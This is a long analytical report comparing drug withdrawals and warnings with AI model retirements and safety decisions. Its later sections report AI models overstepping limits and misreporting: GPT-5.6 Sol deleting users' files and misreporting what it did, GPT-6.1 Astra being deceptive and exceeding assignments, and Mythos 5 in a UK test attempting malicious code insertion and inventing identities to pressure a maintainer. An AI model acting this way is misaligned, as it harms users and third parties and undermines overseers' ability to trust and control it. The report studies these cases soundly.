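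The hashtag also selects for one opinion, since anyone relieved to be free of GPT-4o had no reason to write #keep4o. Lai notes that people write posts for an audience and may heighten their grief for effect, and the average account in that study posted nearly four times. But someone in a serious crisis may be unable to post, so the actual harm could be larger or smaller than the posts suggest.

The percentages also depend heavily on method. Naito found attachment in 38 per cent of English posts and Lai in 27 per cent, although both studied the same week and mostly the same platform. They used different search terms and definitions. Neither figure measures the share of GPT-4o's users who were attached to it, let alone the share who came to harm.

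National suicide statistics would not settle the matter either. If losing GPT-4o had doubled the suicide rate among 800,000 people for a month, about six more people would have died, too few to notice in the national figures.

### Replika and Soulmate

Two earlier cases involved apps designed for companionship. In February 2023, Replika, whose users create a chatbot friend or partner, removed erotic role-play. Days earlier, Italy's data protection authority had ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. Raffaele Ciriello and colleagues wrote a case study of the change, and according to Lai's summary, users described it as equivalent to their companion's death. Moderators of a Reddit forum for Replika users posted links to suicide-prevention services, evidently fearing that people would harm themselves. Nobody has published a count of those who did.

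*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) describes a Harvard Business School study in which Replika users reported more satisfaction with their AI companion than with close friends. Only close family ranked higher. About 37 per cent called their Replika a partner. These users had chosen a companion app, so the share among ordinary ChatGPT users is surely much lower. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

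Replika restored role-play for its existing users in March 2023, but the Soulmate app closed for good later that year. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher, surveyed a few dozen Soulmate users about what the loss meant to them. Some saw it as the deletion of a piece of software, while others described it as a departure or a death.

Banks also found that people's view of their companion affected how they coped. Those who thought of it as a personality that could exist anywhere tried to rebuild it on another service, while those who thought it existed only inside Soulmate grieved. This suggests that letting users export their conversations and settings to another service would be an easy way to soften a withdrawal. It would not help everyone. Lai found few people in the #keep4o posts who talked about moving, because most of them regarded the model itself as the companion.

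Even the API was only a partial substitute for those people. Wu notes that OpenAI removed the API version closest to ChatGPT's GPT-4o on 17 February 2026, four days after the retirement. The newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, before some of the changes that gave the model the personality its users remembered.

### Whether the replacements were safer

Most people who lost GPT-4o in ChatGPT could use newer OpenAI models the same day. Whether those models were a worse option depends on how they respond to a person in distress, which Keeman and Keeman tried to measure in March 2026.

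A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten turns each, in which a user confides in the AI about problems such as panic attacks, loneliness or thoughts of suicide. The researchers ran each script five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which produced 2,100 responses. An automated judge then scored every response from 1 to 10 on six qualities. The average scores for the three that matter most here were:

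| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Noticing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy between GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better at noticing a crisis and somewhat more willing to give advice that it should have left to a professional. The gaps were larger at particular moments than on average. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for noticing the crisis dropped to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But when a user described panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored only 7.64.

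The paper goes too far in concluding that users who complained of lost empathy had misdiagnosed the change. All three models scored near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for a difference to appear, and a judge that gives high scores for good clinical practice may not measure the warmth that users missed. The judge was a product of Michael Keeman's own company, and no one had yet checked its scores against those of human experts. Subscribers who lost GPT-4o could also move to larger models than GPT-5-mini.

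Still, nothing in the results suggests that OpenAI's own replacements were more dangerous overall, and they may well have been safer for a teenager in crisis. The comparison doesn't cover people who left for other companies' companion apps or for open-weight models with their safeguards removed. Only 2.3 per cent of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. Nobody seems to have followed a group of former GPT-4o users to see where they went, so it is unclear whether some moved to more dangerous products, as some OxyContin users moved to heroin.

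### Lost work

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until 28 April. The block gave researchers an early chance to study how losing an AI model affects work, because they could compare developers in Italy with developers elsewhere in Europe, who kept access.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), tracked the output of more than 8,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. In the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, Italian programmers produced about 50 per cent less than those in other European countries, and then recovered. They may have recovered quickly by getting around the block, since Google searches for bypass tools and use of the anonymity network Tor both rose in Italy.

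*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same economists, compared over 36,000 GitHub users by experience. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The simple account that output halved does not hold in this larger sample, and some beginners may have been relying on ChatGPT when they would have done better without it.

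Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues used share prices to study the effects of the ban. While it lasted, Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI had returns about 9 per cent lower than less exposed ones. The gap seems far too large to be explained by four weeks without a chatbot. Investors were probably also guessing how strictly Italy would regulate AI in the years to come, so the figure is a poor measure of lost work.

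Italy's experience may understate how much a full withdrawal would disrupt users. Italians could keep using ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which wouldn't help if a developer switched off a hosted model everywhere. ChatGPT was also only four months old, and few firms had built products on it. But users in 2023 had few good alternatives, whereas a company that loses a model now can usually switch to a competitor's within days if its software allows it.

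The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 could have been a second test. But neither Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, nor the security professionals who protested seem to have published any figure for the work they lost.

### Which AI harms researchers have measured

The evidence about sudden loss of an AI model is uneven:

| Possible harm | Evidence | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
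| Less work done | GitHub output during Italy's ban | Measured, with results that vary by experience |
| Use of workarounds | Search and Tor data from Italy | Measured for a national block only |
| Grief and distress | Posts about GPT-4o, studies of Replika and Soulmate users | Reported by users, frequency unknown |
| Self-harm after losing a model | Fears expressed by forum moderators | No count or comparison |
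| A less safe replacement | 210 scripted conversations with OpenAI models | Measured in models, not in users |
| Weaker cyber defence | Statements by security staff in June 2026 | Reported only |

People in Italy adapted quickly, so the measured harm to work would justify giving users days or weeks of notice before withdrawing a dangerous model, but not keeping a model that contributes to deaths available for months. Users' reported distress might justify a longer phase-out, but only if it leads to harm like that seen in opioid patients, and there is no evidence yet that it does.

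OpenAI could find out whether retiring GPT-4o harmed users by comparing its heavy users with equally heavy users of other models, before and after the retirement, as Kim and colleagues compared patients on recalled and unaffected drugs. It already has a way to detect explicit signs of suicidal planning, and in October 2025 it estimated that they appeared in the conversations of 0.15 per cent of weekly users. At that rate, 800,000 GPT-4o users would include about 1,200 such people a week, and a rise of a fifth would add 240, far outside normal variation. With only 40,000 users, the same rise would add 12 people, too few to stand out in a single week. Some users would leave ChatGPT and drop out of the data, as patients who gave up treatment did in the US valsartan study, so OpenAI would also need to survey them.

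## Whether regulators act too late or too soon

Keeping a product on sale can harm people, and so can removing it. A decision-maker underreacts by failing to act, or acting late, against a product whose risks outweigh its benefits, and overreacts by acting against one whose benefits outweigh its risks.

| | Risks outweigh benefits | Benefits outweigh risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Regulator removes or restricts it** | Correct, if prompt | Overreaction: users lose something useful or switch to something worse |
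| **Regulator leaves it on sale** | Underreaction: users or third parties suffer avoidable harm | Correct |

Critics of the FDA put rofecoxib and troglitazone in the bottom left because both drugs left the market years after the first warnings. A drug can belong in different columns for different patients, as natalizumab did. A regulator can decide sensibly on the evidence it has and still be wrong, so the fair test is what it could have known at the time.

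### Why hindsight misleads

Suppose a drug causes 50 deaths a year from liver failure and prevents 200 deaths from heart attacks. If it stays on sale, each of the 50 deaths leaves a hospital record and a grieving family, who may sue. If a regulator removes it, 200 more people die of heart attacks each year, but nobody can tell which 200, because several hundred thousand Americans have heart attacks every year anyway.

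Mistaken removals also stay hidden because a drug stops generating evidence when its sales end, and its maker then rarely has a reason to pay for a trial that might clear it. A dangerous drug that stays on the market keeps generating reports until someone notices. If an agency makes 20 mistakes of each kind, and researchers eventually discover 80 per cent of the drugs left on sale too long but 10 per cent of those removed too soon, the known record will contain 16 of the first kind and 2 of the second, even though the agency has no bias.

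Early warnings also look clearer once the outcome is known. According to *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency*, only about 5 to 7 per cent of drugs given a safety alert are later withdrawn. An official who read the rofecoxib results in 2000 could not have known that this drug would be one of them.

### How often drugs leave the market

In a 2017 *JAMA* study, Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the FDA had approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third (71 drugs) later needed a new boxed warning, an FDA safety announcement or a withdrawal. Only three were withdrawn for safety reasons. Among the 71, the first such action came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

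Canada withdrew a somewhat larger share. *How safe are new drugs?* reports that 22 (4.2 per cent) of the 528 new drugs approved there between 1990 and 2009 were later withdrawn, nearly all for safety reasons.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports safety actions for 69 per cent of 52 cancer drugs approved under the FDA's accelerated procedure between 2011 and 2020, compared with Downing's one in three. Much of the gap arises because this study counted every new warning on a label, however minor. Six of the drugs got a new boxed warning and two left the market for safety reasons.

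All these rates describe how often regulators acted. They can't show how often regulators should have.

### How long withdrawals take

The fullest evidence on delay comes from two reviews by the same Oxford team. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched the world literature for products withdrawn because of side effects between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first published report of the side effect to the first withdrawal in any country was six years overall and three years for drugs launched after 1960.

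An earlier review, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015), covered only drugs withdrawn because of deaths. It found 95, of which 81 went on sale after 1950. For 47 per cent of those 81, more than two years passed between the first reported death and the first withdrawal. The review concluded that some deaths had been avoidable, and recommended that regulators investigate faster and consider suspending drugs early.

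The six-year delay is less damning than it sounds, because it is counted from a single report, often one doctor's letter about one patient, and no sensible regulator would remove a drug on that alone. The Spanish paper cites another study with a median delay of about one year, measured from the first report that pointed towards withdrawal. The delay also depended on whether the deaths came from overdoses. The average was 13 years when they did, against 4 years for deaths at normal doses, presumably because regulators thought of an overdose as misuse.

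Onakpoya and colleagues also found that side effects of newer drugs were discovered sooner after launch. Some of that improvement must come from the cutoff date of their search. It ended in 2014, so a drug launched in 2000 could appear in the sample only if it was withdrawn within 14 years, while a drug launched in 1960 had 54 years. The same cutoff should make the time between first report and withdrawal look shorter for newer drugs, yet it did not consistently shrink among drugs launched after 1960. That suggests regulators have not become much faster at acting on reports of side effects.

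The larger problem is that both reviews include only withdrawn drugs. They leave out drugs that came under suspicion, stayed on sale and proved safe, as well as dangerous drugs that no country has removed yet. Some of the withdrawn drugs may have been harmless. In 71 per cent of the 462 cases, the best evidence before the withdrawal was case reports, which have no comparison group. The data that critics cite to show regulators were slow therefore also show that regulators often acted on weak evidence.

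Countries often disagreed about whether to withdraw a drug. Only 43 of the 462 products (9 per cent) were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 (39 per cent) were withdrawn in a single country. The first recorded death linked to the painkiller metamizole was in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974, Sweden let it back in 1995 and removed it again in 1999, and other countries kept it throughout with a changed label. If the balance of benefit and risk was the same everywhere, some regulators made the wrong decision. But the balance may have differed, because a side effect can be more common in one population, and a cheap drug is worth more where patients can't afford the alternatives. Onakpoya and colleagues mention both possibilities, along with competing interests.

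### Rosiglitazone

Rosiglitazone (Avandia), GlaxoSmithKline's diabetes pill, allows an unusually clean comparison of regulators, because American and European agencies looked at much the same evidence and announced different decisions on the same day.

Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski raised the alarm in 2007 with an analysis of 42 pooled trials, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They counted 86 heart attacks among patients on rosiglitazone and 72 among the comparison patients. Combining all patients from the trials that had any heart attacks gives almost the same rate in each group, about 0.6 per cent. But one long trial had twice as many comparison patients as rosiglitazone patients, which inflated the comparison total. When Nissen and Wolski compared patients only with others in the same trial, the odds of a heart attack were 43 per cent higher on rosiglitazone (95 per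 cent confidence interval, 3 to 98 per cent).

GlaxoSmithKline had its own trial, RECORD, with 4,447 patients. Results published in 2009 showed that rosiglitazone made no difference to the combined rate of cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions, though it doubled the risk of heart failure, which doctors already knew about. The company presented this as reassuring. But the confidence interval for heart attacks alone ran from 20 per cent fewer to 63 per cent more, so the results were compatible with Nissen and Wolski's estimate. Patients and doctors also knew who was taking which drug, which could have affected what they reported.

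When the FDA's advisers met in July 2010, 12 of the 33 voted to withdraw rosiglitazone, 17 wanted stronger warnings or restrictions, 3 wanted no change and 1 abstained. On 23 September the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending the drug. The FDA limited it to patients already taking it and those whom other drugs could not help. It also ordered an independent team at Duke University to re-examine the records of the RECORD trial. The team broadly confirmed the original result, and in November 2013 the FDA lifted most of its limits. It removed the rest in 2015, but the drug never returned to the European market.

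Later evidence doesn't settle whether Europe overreacted to rosiglitazone. In the *BMJ* in 2020, Joshua Wallach and colleagues used individual patients' data that had not been available in 2007. They estimated that heart attacks were 17 per cent more common on the drug, with an interval from 8 per cent fewer to 51 per cent more. A combined measure that included heart failure and deaths was a third higher.

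Europe's decision still seems easier to defend, because most patients could take pioglitazone, a closely related drug without the same heart-attack signal. If the suspension was a mistake, it was a minor one, although pioglitazone has problems of its own, including heart failure and a suspected link to bladder cancer. The American reversal changed little in practice. By 2013 only about 3,000 Americans were still taking rosiglitazone, and few doctors went back to prescribing it.

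### The antidepressant warnings

A regulator can also cause an overreaction without withdrawing a product. In 2004 the FDA pooled 24 trials of antidepressants in more than 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4 per cent of those on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2 per cent of those on placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide. That October the FDA ordered a boxed warning, and in 2007 it extended the warning to people aged 18 to 24. The FDA asked doctors to watch young patients closely but did not tell them to stop treatment.

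In the *BMJ* in 2014, Christine Lu and colleagues examined what followed in 11 US health plans, using an interrupted time series as the co-proxamol studies did. By the second year, antidepressant use was 31 per cent below trend among adolescents and 24 per cent below among young adults. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs were 22 per cent above trend among adolescents and 34 per cent above among young adults, but suicides did not change. The increases amounted to 2 and 4 more poisonings per 100,000 people, or about 77 more in a population of 2.5 million.

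The team used those poisonings as a stand-in for suicide attempts because hospital records often don't show what a patient intended. Catherine Barber, Matthew Miller and Deborah Azrael argued in the same journal that this was a poor measure. It misses most suicide attempts, since people who overdose often take ordinary painkillers, and it includes accidents and recreational use of stimulants and sedatives. Other sources, such as surveys of high-school students, showed no similar jump.

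Reviews of the literature have not settled the argument. In 2020 Glen Spielmans and colleagues concluded that the trials justified the warning and that the studies linking it to harm were weak. In 2024 Stephen Soumerai, who had worked on the 2014 paper, and colleagues published a review in *Health Affairs* of the studies with the strongest designs. They concluded that after the warnings doctors diagnosed and treated depression less often, and that poisonings and suicides rose.

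The most alarming estimate, by Lu, Soumerai and others in 2020, is nearly 6,000 additional suicides among young Americans in six years. They assumed that the fall in youth suicide during the 1990s would otherwise have continued. But according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the rate for ages 10 to 24 had been flat since 2000, three years before the FDA's first public advisory. If the decline had already ended, the estimate is much too high.

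Studies have firmly established that treatment fell after the warnings, but not that suicides rose. Doctors also did little of the close monitoring that the FDA had asked for. Elaine Morrato and colleagues found in 2008 that doctors saw young patients no more often after the warnings than before. The warnings therefore put some people off treatment without making it safer for the others, which is a bad result even if it caused no deaths.

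### RotaShield

Wyeth's vaccine RotaShield protected infants against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea. The FDA licensed it in August 1998. In trials, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants and 1 of about 4,600 on placebo had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. The difference could easily have been due to chance.

By July 1999 doctors had reported 15 cases of intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction, after vaccination with RotaShield. On this limited evidence, the CDC advised doctors to stop using the vaccine while it investigated, and Wyeth withdrew it in October. A large study by Trudy Murphy and colleagues confirmed the link in 2001, and experts later settled on a risk of about 1 in 10,000.

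Whether RotaShield should have been withdrawn depends on the country. If all of the roughly 4 million babies born in the US each year had received it, about 400 would have developed the complication, and most of those would have recovered with hospital treatment. Rotavirus hospitalized more than 50,000 American children and killed between 20 and 60 each year. On those numbers alone, even the American decision is debatable. But parents accept very little risk in a vaccine for a healthy baby, and officials feared that a scandal would put them off other vaccines.

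In poorer countries, the vaccine's benefits would have far outweighed its risks. Rotavirus was then killing about 440,000 young children a year worldwide, or roughly 1 child in 300. For every million infants vaccinated, a vaccine that worked half the time would have prevented about 1,650 of some 3,300 deaths and caused about 100 bowel obstructions. Even if every obstruction had been fatal because no surgeon was available, the vaccine would have saved about 16 children for each one it killed.

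No poor country adopted RotaShield. The World Health Organization discussed the possibility in 2000, but health ministers did not want to give children in their countries a vaccine that America had rejected. The two successors reached most markets from 2006, after each was tested in more than 60,000 infants to rule out a risk as large as RotaShield's. The WHO recommended them for all countries in 2009.

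The withdrawal can't be blamed for every rotavirus death in those years. RotaShield was expensive, nobody had yet shown how well it worked in Africa or Asia, and other vaccines took years to reach poor countries even without a scandal. Still, the FDA and the CDC had no duty to consider children outside the US, and in practice their decision applied to those children too. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models also took effect worldwide.

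### Why regulators might lean one way

The economist Sam Peltzman gave the classic argument that regulators are too cautious. In 1962, after thalidomide, Congress required companies to prove that a drug works before they could sell it. Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs then fell from about 40 a year to about 16, with little improvement in their quality. He concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. Economists usually explain such caution by officials' fear of blame. Officials may be called before a Senate committee if they approve a lethal drug, but they rarely hear from the people a delayed drug would have saved.

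Critics of Peltzman reply that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962 and that many of the drugs the law kept out did not work. His evidence also concerns approval, not withdrawal. The FDA's critics argue that fear of blame makes officials slow to approve drugs. Once a drug is approved, the same fear should make them quick to remove it, because the deaths it causes are more visible than the deaths it prevents. RotaShield was withdrawn quickly, as this predicts, but rofecoxib and troglitazone were not.

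Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, has an explanation that covers more of the record. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), he argues that the FDA's influence rests on its reputation among doctors, scientists, companies and politicians, and that the agency acts to protect that reputation. Withdrawing a drug amounts to admitting that approving it was a mistake, so an agency that cares about looking competent will be slow to approve drugs and slow to remove them. The theory is hard to test because a threatened reputation can also explain a hasty withdrawal after a scandal.

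Other critics focus on which office makes the decision. In 2004, David Graham told a Senate committee that the FDA had a built-in conflict of interest, because the office that approved drugs also decided what to do when they proved dangerous, and the safety office could only advise. The rosiglitazone dispute followed that pattern. In 2010 the head of the safety office favoured withdrawal and the head of the office that approves new drugs did not. The disagreement could reflect the approving office's wish to defend its earlier decision, or its greater familiarity with how drugs benefit patients.

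*Why are there deadly drugs?* (Lexchin, 2015) adds earlier causes: trials that hide harms, weak systems for reporting them, and regulators that release too little of what they know. Industry money is blamed most often. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund FDA reviews, in return for deadlines. Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, and Downing's team found the same in its sample. This is evidence that deadlines rush approvals, but it does little to explain why withdrawals are late.

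Onakpoya and colleagues note that some researchers would give decisions about drug withdrawals to an independent body, while others would rather strengthen the FDA's own monitoring. AI companies have not yet reached that debate. The same company tests a model, approves it, earns money from it and decides whether to withdraw it, so it has every motive that might delay a withdrawal.

### The GPT-5.6 data losses

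OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a small example of a developer leaving a faulty model on sale. OpenAI published the model's safety report, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), on 9 July. Within a week, three developers had separately complained that the flagship version, Sol, had deleted local files or live data while working on their systems. One said the damage began after the task was finished, according to *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026).

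OpenAI had known about the risk. According to Drecksler's (2026) summary of a TechCrunch report, the system card described Sol as "overly agentic". Sol could take destructive actions that a user had not clearly forbidden, and then misreport what it had done. In one documented example, it deleted the wrong virtual machines. OpenAI said such behaviour should be rare but conceded that Sol exceeded users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 did.

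In mid-July, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the company had looked into "a handful of reports" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most came from people who had given the model full access to their computer and were running Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, without a sandbox to confine it to one isolated area. The model would try to point HOME, the setting programs use to find a user's personal folder, to a temporary folder. It would then delete the personal folder by mistake.

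OpenAI does not appear to have withdrawn the model over this. That looks reasonable if the reports were few relative to the number of users, since a sandbox prevents most of the harm and a backup can undo it. The case against OpenAI is that it relied on a warning in a long technical document, and troglitazone showed that a warning may change little. Nobody outside the company knows how many people run Codex with full access and no sandbox, or how many lost files without reporting it. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* describes significant losses among users globally, but an AI system wrote that summary from news articles, so it adds no independent count.

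### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI acted much earlier with GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026, it said it would not release the model in October as planned because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model did not follow instructions closely enough and was more deceptive about what it had and had not done (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, 2026). She said it also used outside tools and went beyond its assignments without asking.

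These faults resemble the ones OpenAI had listed for GPT-5.6, which it released. They may have been worse in GPT-6.1 Astra, or OpenAI may have raised its standard after the summer's incidents. GPT-6.1 Astra was also easier to cancel because no customer had built anything on it, and GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only a few weeks.

If the cancellation was an overreaction, it did the kind of harm Peltzman worried about, because people missed out on work a better model would have done for them and will never know it. OpenAI has published too little for outsiders to judge whether it overreacted. But a developer that finds it easier to stop a model before release than after should run its most demanding tests before release.

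### Mythos 5 after the UK test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a more serious incident in July. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, which were meant to attack a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, models also took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

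Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but he refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it said several cases had come close to causing it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, both in one of its 35 runs.

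Nine in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. AISI had connected the models to the internet and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking to see what the models could do. Some runs also contained a faulty instruction that made the task look impossible by permitted means. The runs were not fully independent either, because one agent left public messages that later ones found and used.

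AISI published its findings on 4 August. There is no public sign that any approved organisation then lost access to Mythos 5. Anthropic's list of Mythos announcements shows no change in access between the end of the June order and the release of the next version, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, describes a pause in external hacking tests of unreleased models and in some of the company's own tests and training. Anthropic had also asked testers to seal their test environments and monitor them in real time, but it was still writing similar rules for organisations that used Mythos 5.

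The same document weakens the obvious defence of leaving the model available. AISI correctly stressed that the public can't get these models in the form it tested, but Anthropic states that Mythos 5 "likewise runs without cyber safeguards" when approved partners use it. In that respect, the test was close to how customers actually used the model, though few would set it an almost impossible task and leave it alone with an internet connection.

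Later research offers evidence both for and against keeping the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. That makes its conduct harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding. But the team found similar results in other companies' models, so removing Mythos 5 alone might have moved its users to models that were little better.

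Anthropic's next version, Mythos 5.1, was probably better than Mythos 5. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that severely harmful actions occurred in about 30 per cent of the company's simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 per cent with Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the simulation doesn't predict real behaviour. AISI could not check the improvement before release because Anthropic declined to let it test Mythos 5.1. Anthropic limited the new version to selected US organisations, but AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5 under a similar limit. The reason for the change remains unclear.

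### What would settle the AI cases

None of the recent AI decisions can go into the table of errors yet, but it is possible to say what would put them there:

| Decision | Underreaction if | Overreaction if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI restores GPT-4o in 2025 and retires it in 2026 | It worsened crises that newer models would have eased, so it should have stayed off | Its retirement did heavy users more harm than the model did |
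| US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Not applicable, unless officials lifted it before the danger had passed | The bypass gave attackers nothing they lacked |
| OpenAI leaves GPT-5.6 on sale | Many users lost data they could not recover | Not applicable |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | Not applicable | Modest safeguards would have contained the faults |
| Anthropic leaves Mythos 5 with approved users | It acts this way in partners' ordinary work | Not applicable |

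Even if every row were settled, five decisions could not show whether AI companies or governments tend to overreact or underreact. If each mistake were equally likely to be either, five mistakes would all be of the same kind one time in 16. The five decisions also came from only two companies and one government department, while the rules were changing. They are well known because something went wrong or somebody protested, so the count misses cases where a developer investigates an alarm, rightly decides to do nothing and tells nobody.

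The Oxford reviews covered 462 withdrawals but could not measure how often regulators overreacted, because they lacked a list of the drugs that regulators investigated and kept on the market. AI developers could avoid this problem by recording every serious safety alarm about a released model, what they knew at the time and what they decided, even when they took no action.

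## How withdrawals are announced

A regulator can be right about a drug and still do harm by announcing its decision badly. Patients may stop a medicine they should have kept taking, or blame a new one for symptoms it didn't cause. This harm is usually hard to separate from the harm of losing the product. A British warning in 1995 largely avoids that problem because the drugs it covered stayed on sale.

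### The British pill scare

In July 1995 the World Health Organization gave Britain's Medicines Control Agency early evidence that some newer contraceptive pills caused more blood clots than older ones. Two more studies had similar results. On 13 October the Committee on Safety of Medicines, which advised the agency, concluded that doctors and the public needed to know urgently, before any of the studies were published.

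Hansard (1995), the official record of Parliament, gives the Health Secretary's account of what followed. The agency posted letters to 190,000 doctors and pharmacists on Wednesday 18 October and planned to tell the public on Thursday afternoon, to give doctors the morning to read them. But the first letters did not go out until 4.30 pm, according to a later answer in Hansard. Journalists began calling at about 9 am on Thursday, and the agency brought its announcement forward to midday. Harriet Harman, speaking for the opposition, complained that some doctors still had no letter by the end of Friday and had to advise patients based on what they had seen on the news.

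The Health Secretary, Stephen Dorrell, replied that nobody could privately brief 190,000 professionals hours before their patients heard. He was probably right, but if so, the agency should not have planned around a head start for doctors. Even a doctor who had the letter could not check it. Guillebaud (1995) pointed out in *Advising women on which pill to take* that the letter rested on three unpublished studies that most doctors could not see.

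Officials sensibly told women to keep taking their pills until they had seen a doctor, and explained that the clot risk on the seven brands was about half the risk in pregnancy. But most people heard that the pills doubled the risk of a clot.

The government published approximate yearly rates that December, in another answer in Hansard:

| Group | Clots per 100,000 women a year |
| --- | --- |
| Not on the pill | 5 |
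| Older pills | 15 |
| Newer pills | 30 |
| Pregnant | 60 |

The relative risk is 30 divided by 15, so the newer pills did double the risk of a clot. The absolute difference is 15 per 100,000, so about 6,700 women would have to switch to an older pill for a year to prevent one clot. Most clots are not fatal. The government estimated that its advice would prevent 100 to 150 clots and about two deaths a year if every doctor followed it. Those figures imply between 670,000 and a million users, so each user's added risk of death was between about 1 in 330,000 and 1 in 500,000 a year. A woman who stopped the pill and became pregnant would double her clot risk instead of halving it by switching to an older pill.

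### What the warning did

Most women seem to have followed the advice. The Independent reported a study for the Office for National Statistics suggesting that perhaps one pill user in twenty stopped because of the warning. That was enough to affect the national abortion rate, which rose from 14.5 per 1,000 women in October 1995 to 16 per 1,000 the following June.

Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health information and health outcomes*, made the most careful estimate of the effect. They compared the change in conceptions after October 1995 with the change at the same time a year earlier, which removes the usual seasonal pattern. Over five months, conceptions rose by about 7 per cent, abortions by 9 per cent and births by 6 to 7 per cent. Abortions rose most among teenagers, by nearly 13 per cent, and births rose most among women outside the labour force. They found no similar jump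 in 1996 or 1997. The rise didn't begin until two or three months after the warning, so other causes could have contributed, though women who stop taking the pill don't all conceive at once.

In Scientific American's *Knowing Your Chances*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his co-authors cite an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales in the following year, with one additional birth for each additional abortion. But Del Bono and colleagues found about three additional births for each additional abortion.

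If doctors followed the advice, the warning probably still reduced the number of clots, even though pregnancy carries a higher clot risk than the pills did. The article calls that higher risk ironic, but at the official rate, 26,000 additional pregnancies would cause only about 16 clots, and 52,000, the total if only a quarter ended in abortion, would cause about 31. The warning's main harm was the pregnancies themselves, at least 170 for every clot prevented.

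That ratio depends on how dangerous the pills were, which researchers continued to dispute. Del Bono and colleagues write that later evidence disproved the original studies, but European regulators disagree. The European Medicines Agency's *Combined hormonal contraceptives*, a review completed in 2013, gives rates of 9 to 12 clots per 10,000 users a year for the newer pills and 5 to 7 for the older ones. That difference is about three times the 1995 estimate. On those figures, the warning would have prevented three times as many clots and led to at least 60 pregnancies for each clot prevented.

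Critics mostly objected to how the committee made its announcement. Stewart-Brown and Pyper (1996) raised this objection in *CSM should rethink its approach for such announcements*, but accepted the committee's reading of the evidence and its timing. They cited an estimate that making the announcement before publication had saved one life and prevented 80 clots.

A better announcement might not have avoided the pregnancies. The Office for National Statistics lists earlier pill scares in 1976–77, 1983 and 1986 that also coincided with rises in conceptions, so women may react this way to almost any alarm about the pill. But officials could have predicted the reaction from that record and arranged more clinic appointments and telephone lines before the announcement. The agency's 2013 advice was clearer. It began by telling women who had no problems with their pill that they had no reason to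 stop, and it gave the yearly rates beside the rate for women not using the pill.

### How people respond to other drug warnings

In a 2012 review in *Medical Care*, Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues examined 49 studies of FDA drug warnings. Some warnings changed prescribing quickly and sharply, but many had a delayed effect or none. Warnings about a single drug tended to reduce its use the most, though the share of patients who moved to a related drug varied widely. Repeated warnings had larger but slower effects, and reduced use more among new patients than existing ones.

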